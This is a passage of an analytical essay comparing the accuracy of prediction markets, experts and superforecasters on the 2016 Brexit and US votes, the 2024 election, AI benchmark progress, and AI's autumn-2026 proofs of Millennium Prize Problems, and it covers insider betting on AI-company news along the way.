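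Both markets were heavily traded. Betfair's customers matched £51 million of bets in seven hours, and the trades in sterling futures covered about $5.5 billion. A market is semi-strong efficient if its prices immediately reflect all public information. Auld and Linton concluded that both markets failed this test, though Betfair came closer. Around 4 a.m., a trader could have sold pounds, bet on Remain at Betfair as insurance, and made up to 7% in about two hours at very little risk.

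Auld and Linton also calculated that Betfair's prices would have been reasonable only to a trader who believed the correlation between areas was about 0.02. At that correlation, a large Leave vote in Sunderland is almost no help in predicting the vote in Swindon. Some American modellers made the same mistake that year when they treated the states as independent.

Auld and Linton knew the result when they built their model, so its performance calls for some caution. But they used only information that was public before the count. Even with a correlation of 0.18, the lowest they thought plausible, the model reached 99% about an hour and a half before Betfair did. So the fact that outsiders sometimes win may justify the price at 10 p.m., but not the price at 3 a.m.

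### Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024

Clinton's chance of winning was 81% on PredictIt and 89% on PredictWise, not far from the 88% average of six published statistical forecasts. Traders may have reached similar numbers independently, but the simplest explanation is that they read the forecasts. Both figures were higher than FiveThirtyEight's 71%.

PredictIt gave Leave a 16% chance and Trump 19%. If both prices were fair, the chance of both upsets was about 3%. This figure overstates the case against markets, because people remember these two votes for being upsets. Still, *Prediction Markets Redux* says prediction markets fell out of favour after 2016.

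The 2024 election restored prediction markets' reputation. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, gave Trump a 58% chance of beating Kamala Harris, while most poll-based forecasts showed a very close race, according to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026). After Trump won, Marketplace's *Prediction markets got Trump’s victory right* (2024) credited bettors with knowing something that traditional forecasters didn't.

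One election provides very little evidence for that. Polymarket gave the actual result a 58% probability, only 1.16 times the 50% from a forecaster who called the race a coin toss. Raising that ratio to about 20 would take 20 such successes in a row, or 80 years of presidential elections.

Looking at many contracts is more informative than looking at a few. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, prices favored the correct outcome in 93% of PredictIt's contracts, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

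These percentages do not measure calibration. An exchange that prices every favourite at 67% is perfectly calibrated if two-thirds of them win. The exchanges also offered different kinds of bets. Kalshi and especially Polymarket took bets on exact winning margins or on whether a candidate would say a particular word, and these were the least accurate. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that once Clinton and Huang allowed for this, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, but PredictIt was still ahead. PredictIt was also the only one of the three that limited how much a customer could stake. Contracts with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

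Clinton and Huang's findings on efficiency are worse for the markets. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and the prices often did not move together from day to day. A Trump contract and a Harris contract should together have cost $1, since one of them was bound to pay $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. If they cost 52 and 45 cents, buying both would guarantee a profit of three cents before fees. In an efficient market such gaps close quickly, but these became more common as the election approached.

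Prices on different exchanges are not independent forecasts either. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the same election to find which ones moved first when new information arrived. Polymarket and Betfair accounted for nearly 85% of this "price discovery", so an average of all nine prices mostly reflected those two markets and the others that followed them.

### Five percent to fifty in a week

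After AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the price of a contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. Forecasters on Metaculus had not expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until about 2035. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The writer Patrick McKenzie reported the price change, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked it to a contract on Kalshi.

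A jump from 5% to 50% should be rare. If prices are fair, half of all contracts that reach 50% go on to pay, so at most one in ten contracts priced at 5% can ever reach 50%. But rational traders could have produced this one. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that AI would soon be able to solve problems this hard, and that if it could, P versus NP had a 50% chance of being solved before 2028. Those beliefs imply a price of 5%. The Riemann proof then shows that AI can solve such problems, and the price rises to 50%.

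Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, but he thought the old price was too low. He had no strong opinion about the new price for 2028 and objected more to the prices for other dates. He thought a 16% chance of a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026 was too high, and that the chances for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low and made no sense. If he is right, traders reacted to the news without making the prices for different dates consistent.

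The 5% mattered most for an outsider who wanted a warning, but it was of little use. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living, did not know the contract existed until McKenzie mentioned it.

Markets like this attract little money. A Polymarket contract on whether anyone would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2025 drew 228 traders and about $50,000, according to Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025*. The same page lists a $1.3 million contract on how many times Elon Musk would post online in one week of June 2026. Asterisk counted a few dozen markets on AI with a total volume of $25 million, less than a hundredth of what people bet on the 2024 election through Polymarket alone. Most were bets on which company would have the top-ranked model on a certain date on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. Asterisk's writer, who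 runs a company that sells AI forecasts, considered these markets too poor to inform anyone's decisions.

More trading would probably make markets on AI milestones more accurate. In Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, contracts with more trading were more accurate if they ran for at least 90 days, but not if they were shorter. Contracts on AI milestones usually run for years. Clinton and Huang's result is compatible with Asterisk's because it covered only five weeks.

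Kalshi's early contracts on Covid-19, which averaged $8,000 each, show what can happen without that trading. One was a bet that Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in a week of December 2021. It was at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. Epidemics grow exponentially, as several measures of AI capability do, so this may be a closer parallel to abrupt AI progress than either 2016 vote.

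### Slow money and disputed payouts

Even a well-informed trader may have no reason to correct a price if the profit takes too long to arrive. Suppose a contract on an event before 2028 costs 5 cents in mid-November 2026, and a trader is sure the true chance is 1%. The opposite contract costs 95 cents and pays $1 with 99% probability, so the expected gain is 4 cents, or 4.2% over thirteen and a half months. A savings account at 4% a year would earn slightly more with no risk, so the trader leaves the price alone. Readers then can't tell from the price whether the chance is 5% or 1%.

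Distant deadlines can also make a price too low. At the same interest rate, someone who is certain that a result will arrive just before 2035 should pay no more than 73 cents today for a $1 contract on it (1 ÷ 1.04⁸). This could explain some of the low prices that puzzled Mowshowitz. An exchange can reduce both problems by paying interest on customers' stakes.

A contract also pays according to its rules, and the event they specify may not be the one the reader cares about. Kalshi's contract on the next Millennium Prize pays only when the Clay Mathematics Institute officially announces an award, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, but the institute didn't announce his prize until 2010. Before the proofs of autumn 2026, the price for an award before 2027 was 3%, which was not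 an estimate of the chance of a proof. A trader who had correctly predicted the month of the Riemann proof could still have lost money on that contract.

Even simple events cause disputes. In February 2026, bettors disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced and appeared to mouth the lyrics. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes, while Polymarket paid the full dollar. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that with thousands of markets resolving each month, some are bound to depend on edge cases. A market on whether an AI has "automated research" would be much harder to settle.

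### Trading on a laboratory's secrets

YouGov's point that no special knowledge exists applies to a referendum but not to an AI company, whose staff can know a model's test results or release date while outsiders are still guessing. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN's similar distinction between election outcomes and questions such as what a politician will say in a speech, which speechwriters already know. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, has published a timeline running from 6 October to 16 November. For part of that period, he had evidence that Metaculus forecasters could not see.

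Insiders who trade on such evidence make the price more accurate, at the expense of the people who trade with them. Suppose outsiders think a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, and one order in five comes from an insider who knows the answer. If the answer is yes, 60% of orders will be to buy (all the insiders' orders and half of the rest), compared with 40% if it is no. A single buy order therefore raises the chance of yes to 60%, and a sensible seller will charge 60 cents. Once buy orders outnumber sell orders by five, the chance is 88%.

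Someone who only reads the price gets this information for free. An outsider who trades pays 60 cents for a contract that is worth 50 based on the outsider's own information. If outsiders stay away, insiders have nobody to bet against and the price stops getting more accurate. One reason McKenzie gave for not betting on P versus NP was that he did not think he had "a superior whisper network on this question than the marginal buyer".

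There is good evidence that people bet on AI companies' secrets:

- OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome.
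- Four accounts made over $13,000 by betting in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, as The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th.
- In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million on Polymarket from confidential data, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. These are allegations, and Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* explains that the bets concerned Google's rankings of the year's most searched people, which have nothing to do with AI.

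Only the firing is a confirmed case. A new account that makes one large winning bet looks suspicious, but among many thousands of bettors a few will do that by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for 13 such accounts in 40 hours, though some may have been following the first. Outsiders can catch up by watching trades, which are public on Polymarket under pseudonyms. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a study of 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes, points out that speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time.

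The suspicious bets on OpenAI were all about launches or the chief executive's job, not what a model would be able to do. The P versus NP contract suggests that prices are less likely to reflect secrets about capabilities. Anyone who knew in mid-November that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved had an excellent reason to buy the contract at 5 cents, yet the price didn't rise until around the time the public found out. Perhaps nobody who knew was willing to trade on it. The market for Polymarket's Millennium contracts was so small that they could have won only a few thousand dollars, which is not much for someone who might lose a job at an AI company.

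Prediction markets and employers also disagree about whether insiders should trade. The markets have courted people with inside information and described their bets as a useful signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Companies are extending their insider trading bans to cover these markets. The better those bans work, the more an AI contract will resemble the referendum market YouGov described, in which everyone trades on the same public evidence.

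When insiders apparently traded on AI companies, their bets gave little notice. The browser bets came less than two days before the launch, and the GPT-5.2 bets about a week before the release. A price that moves two days ahead can help a journalist or a rival company, but a government that needs months to prepare for a new capability would learn of it at practically the same time as everyone else.

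## Expert judgment and superforecasters: base rates, consensus and who underestimated AI

Governments and companies that need more warning than insiders' bets provide usually ask specialists or superforecasters to reason from public evidence. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers identified the first superforecasters in a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, did much better than any other, according to Penn Today's *Penn-trained ‘Superforecasters’ Outpredict Pundits in 2016 Elections*. In 2016 both superforecasters and experts expected Remain and Clinton to win. Both groups later underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off.

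### From a base rate to a forecast

A careful forecaster starts with the base rate, which is how often an event happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, uses the example of a war between North and South Korea that kills more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. A good forecaster might start from 14%, because only one of the seven decades from 1946 to 2015 included such a war, while a poor forecaster guesses 90% because North Korea seems crazy.

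The forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case, often by breaking it into parts. If there is a 40% chance of a serious border clash and a 25% chance that a clash would grow into a war, the chance of a war starting this way is 10%. A forecaster who considers both this estimate and the base rate might settle on 12%.

News changes the estimate again. Suppose North Korea calls up its reserves, which it is three times as likely to do if war is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of war triple from 12:88 to 36:88, which raises the probability of war to 29%.

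Some people are consistently better at this than others. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between participants' accuracy in one year and the next, which is too high for luck to explain. The method can also work for some unusual events. Superforecasters foresaw Trump's success in the Republican primaries when most pundits did not. One of them, Jean-Pierre Beugoms, told Penn Today that he had examined the pundits' reasons why Trump could not win the nomination and found that none applied.

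But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that forecasting skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. The method itself can also fail when a case is novel.

A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts as similar. Based on the nine earlier elections in which a party sought a third or later consecutive term, Clinton had a one-in-three chance of winning the popular vote in 2016, while the polls made her the favourite. Atanasov and Joseph, who compared the 2016 forecasts in an article for Good Authority, suggest looking instead at the recent success of populist and authoritarian leaders in the Philippines and Hungary, which might have raised estimates of Trump's chances. They admit that the right comparison is easier to pick in hindsight.

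Experience can teach forecasters to adjust too little. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that predicting no change may score well until a change happens. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 92% chance that a four-year tournament will end without one. People who said 0% will then have a better score than people who gave the correct 2%. Scoring forecasters on hundreds of questions would fix this if the questions were unrelated, because some of the unlikely events would happen. It would not fix it if one development, such as a leap in AI, decided many of the questions at once.

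Updating fails when the truth is not among the possibilities the forecaster has considered. Someone who thinks a benchmark score will rise by either 5 or 10 points a year, and then sees it rise by 40, will become nearly certain that the rate is 10. Sempere suspects that AI often puts forecasters in this position, because observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models.

### Forecasts of the two votes

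*Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum* reports a survey that Jennings and Fisher (2016) ran for the Political Studies Association three weeks before the vote. Of the 2,301 people invited, 596 responded, including 496 academics. Among all respondents, 87% thought Remain was more likely to win and 5% thought Leave was. Among journalists, 97% thought Remain was more likely to win.

The average respondent expected Remain to get 55% of the vote, seven points too high, and turnout to be 61%, eleven points too low. The respondents' probabilities look much better, since on average they gave Leave a 38% chance, while betting markets gave it 26% or less.

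The 38% is hard to reconcile with the other answers. Someone who expects 55% for Remain and still gives Leave a 38% chance must think such forecasts are typically wrong by about 16 points. With a typical error of five points, Leave's chance would be 16%. These are averages across hundreds of people, so each person may have been consistent, but pollsters and journalists gave similar combinations. Jennings and Fisher also noticed that people favoured round numbers, and that many more put Leave's chance just below 50% than just above it. Some respondents may have picked a winner and then moved their probability towards 50% out of general caution. That would have improved their score in 2016 without reflecting any knowledge of how wrong the polls might be.

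Anyone can take part in Good Judgment Open, the project's public site. On the eve of the referendum, its 1,740 forecasters gave Leave a 25% chance (Good Judgment Open, *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain*, 2016). The superforecasters gave Leave 24% on polling day and had never gone above about 40%, according to Western Independent's *Not so Superforecasting* (2016), a critical post on a personal blog. For the American election, 4,493 forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave the Republican a 24% chance (Good Judgment Open, 2016).

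The Brexit figures were reasonable for anyone who trusted the referendum polls as much as general election polls. Someone more cautious about polling for a one-off referendum would have put Leave's chance nearer 37%.

Tetlock told the Financial Times that the superforecasters had long beaten both luck and individual specialists, so one miss did not make their earlier successes look like luck. In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, uses the term "the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" for the mistake of calling a forecast wrong merely because the less likely outcome happened. Both have a point, though Good Judgment Open's crowd favoured the losing side in both votes.

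The site's review of Brexit is harder to defend. In July 2016, Good Judgment Open asked its members what the true probability of a Remain victory had been (*What did you learn from the outcome of Britain's referendum*, 2016). The crowd answered 80%, higher than its 75% forecast before the vote. A Leave victory cannot be evidence that Remain was a stronger favourite than people had thought. However, the question was unscored, and the people who answered it may not have been the ones who made the forecast.

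### Who was copying whom?

On the eve of the referendum, the bookmakers, prediction markets and volunteers in the forecast by Fisher and Shorrocks all gave Remain a 73% to 77% chance, as did Good Judgment Open. The superforecasters gave it 76% the next day. Most of these groups had been free to disagree, so their agreement could suggest that they were right, but it could also mean that they were reading one another's forecasts.

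Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild argued in July 2016 that betting market prices had started to sustain themselves (*Why political betting markets are failing*, Slate, 2016). In their account, informed people distrusted the polls and had heard that markets capture the wisdom of crowds, so they looked up the odds to decide what to believe. They then discounted any news that contradicted the odds, so the odds hardly moved.

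This adjustment can be slow. Suppose the price of Leave is 25p and new polls justify 45p. If traders give the current price four times as much weight as the news, the price rises to 29p. After three such rounds it is about 35p, only halfway from 25p to 45p, and by then people may already have voted.

Gelman and Rothschild cite as evidence that the markets stayed near 25% for Leave throughout the final week, even when polls had Leave ahead. But a stable price can be correct, because many swings in the polls are noise. Gelman (2016), replying to a reader in *Of polls and prediction markets*, conceded that he had often made that argument himself, but he thought traders had gone from overreacting to polls to underreacting.

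Rothschild also suggested that the betting odds might have influenced the polls. A pollster who found Leave ahead could doubt the result because of the odds and adjust it. The late changes in method that moved the final polls two points towards Remain fit this theory, though nobody has shown that the odds caused those changes.

Forecasters can also agree without copying if they all rely on the same precedent. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, undecided voters had mostly chosen the status quo. *How the Smart Money Got the Brexit Vote Wrong*, in strategy+business, explains that bettors expected the same in 2016 and so treated tied polls as a strong sign for Remain. A bookmaker and a superforecaster could have independently arrived at 75% for Remain that way. Share prices, however, did follow the odds, because investors took confidence from the betting markets as well as the polls.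 Stocks rose sharply on the day of the vote.

The American evidence is just as ambiguous. Brookings' *Political prediction markets* found a correlation of 0.82 between prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, and FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Both followed the polls, which would produce a high correlation even if the traders and FiveThirtyEight ignored each other.

The British experts were much less confident than the bettors, so they did not copy the odds. But they may have copied the polls or one another when choosing a winner. Jennings and Fisher warned that a consensus among experts "may just be a sign of groupthink". In 2015, a similar panel had followed the polls and predicted a hung parliament, but the Conservatives won a majority.

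Paying attention to other forecasters can also help. In a later tournament for experts and superforecasters, one participant cited a blog post on how badly earlier forecasters had underestimated AI and took it as a warning not to do the same.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those.

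Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks. Three were about MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. An AI reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

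| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but only if the questions were independent. They were not, because better language models raised all four results. If the four questions amounted to one, the odds would be closer to the typical single ratio, about 2.8 to 1. The experts were better on AI in this tournament, but their winning on all four questions is much weaker evidence than it seems.

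Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

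Superforecasters' poor record on AI and their better record elsewhere could both come from a general tendency to expect less change than specialists do. This tendency would make their forecasts more accurate than specialists' when a technology advances slowly, and less accurate when it advances quickly.

Cautious forecasts did well on most of the questions. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that moved slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Group medians were more accurate than individuals but did not beat the trend rule either.

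Some of the gap between the groups may have depended on who had read the latest news. In July 2022, a language model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that in their first forecasts for 2024, the superforecasters had put the chance of a score above 55% at only 5%. They had failed to anticipate Minerva, but the experts may have heard about it before their forecasts were due.

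Steinhardt, a computer scientist, had been commissioning forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021. He ranked himself and the crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus about level, followed by the tournament's experts and then its superforecasters. His earlier impression that AI experts underestimated progress even more than other people came from hallway conversations, whereas participants in the tournament gave written numbers and were rewarded for accuracy.

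The tournament was also meant to show whose views about long-term risks to trust. It did not, because participants who were accurate about the near future were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

### The monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared several of its forecasts with results up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He chose which questions to discuss.

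| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | Median expert 3.4 hours, superforecaster 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
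| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecasts are Todd's own, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

The programming result is less decisive than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level the median expert had expected in 2030. But a reader of that post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and each additional one adds almost seven points. The forecast also concerned the best score by any model, so one lucky run could permanently raise the record. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight correct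 answers.

The time-horizon forecast is more informative because it reveals what the panel assumed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires about 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which was the long-run rate from 2019 to 2025. METR's estimates of the faster rate since 2024, which are for 50% time horizons, would imply roughly 8 to 11 hours. In effect, the median expert predicted a return to the older, slower trend. A new Anthropic model nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey closed.

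Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too cautious. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 can turn out to be too low as early as May, but nobody can know it was too high until December. A count of misses made in October will therefore consist mostly of underestimates. The panel's misses still count, but Todd's claim that "almost everyone" was too slow needs support from questions whose deadlines have passed.

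### A survey that was mostly right

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents could also give 80% intervals with their forecasts. If the group was well calibrated, about 80% of those intervals should contain the result.

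| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
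| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters correctly expected large gains, so people can forecast rapid AI progress a year ahead. Of their five median benchmark forecasts, one was too high and two were nearly exact, and their intervals were about the right width.

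The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered before the announcement missed this jump, though it was only weeks away, and their forecasts were about 30% too low. Those who answered afterwards overreacted slightly and were about 10% too high, so the overall median fell between the two groups.

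Respondents' largest error was on revenue, and about half of it came from an outdated starting point. The survey organisers gave the companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8, so the forecast would still have been too low.

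### Company leaders

The people who run AI companies know more than any panel, but they also have products to sell and investors to attract. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded three of their predictions, all as misses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

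Three predictions are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. It also grades by deadline, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd judges the leaders less harshly for that reason, and thinks someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. A reader who applied that rule would have beaten most of the experts, though Todd worked it out after the fact.

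The scenario *AI 2027* was also a little too fast overall. Todd reports that events moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualised figure at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### What separated good AI forecasts from bad ones

The length of the forecast mattered less than one might expect. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead did worse than those under one year. In 2026, actual progress nearly overtook the time-horizon panel's forecasts in three weeks, while AI Digest's respondents made good forecasts a year ahead. But an error in the growth rate compounds over time. Someone who expects revenue to triple each year when it grows 4.8 times will be too low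 by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 4.1 after three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would expose such an error before it had compounded for long.

The choice of trend explains more of the misses. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were low partly because some respondents went by how hard the test sounded instead of extrapolating the scores. Todd did extrapolate, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued, but his choice was sensible given what he knew.

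Accuracy also depended on what people were forecasting. In Prieto's tournament, Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. AI Digest's respondents expected three times as much public concern as there was. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, but the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. People who follow AI closely seem prone to underestimate what models will score and to overestimate how quickly the rest of the world will respond. Revenue is the main exception, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

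Expertise in AI helped in 2022, but job titles are a poor guide to accuracy. Sempere notes that his group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than people who expected them later. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the monthly panel had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

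Superforecasters have also predicted when AI will outdo them at forecasting. In February 2026 their median answer was 2028, and the experts' was 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Within months, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had likely caught up, though the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects that conclusion in *Not So Fast*, saying that AI models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients and that Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat the models by a large margin every quarter.

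## The mathematical results of autumn 2026: one surprise, every method compared

In autumn 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that most forecasters had expected to stay open for years or decades. Experts, superforecasters, forecasting platforms, markets and an AI model had put dates or probabilities on such results, so their forecasts can be compared, like those for the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election.

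### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

The Clay Mathematics Institute named its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. In early September OpenAI announced a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Fortune (2026) reported that rumours the weekend before had named the right problem but credited Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had produced the solution together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

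On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, but sources differ on the number. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives 722 manuscripts, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706 significant results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives 377 results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt to a model.

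Some of the October work concerned the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many inputs of interest, and mathematicians had long known that the real part of each is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that it is always 1/2. The October result showed that it is always within 3/8 of 1/2 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

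Levent Alpöge finished a proof of the full hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude on 16 November and announced it on 20 November. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

### What each method had predicted

The table lists the forecasts in roughly the order people made them. Todd reports the first, which comes from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The expert panel's figures come from *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and the superforecasters' figures come from Williams.

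The early Metaculus figures come from the site's own pages, among them Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Mowshowitz reports the last two, as well as Claude's forecast. Manifold is a site where people trade with play money. Its figures come from Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a Manifold market with almost the same title, and Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

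| Forecaster | When | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus (182 people) | By January 2025 | Anyone solves another Millennium problem | 58% before 2028 |
| Metaculus (14 people) | January 2025 | AI alone solves one, and a journal publishes it | Median December 2033 |
| Manifold (46 traders) | July 2025 | AI solves one | 55% by end of 2029 |
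| Manifold (53 traders) | July 2025 | AI solves one | 31% by end of 2029 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
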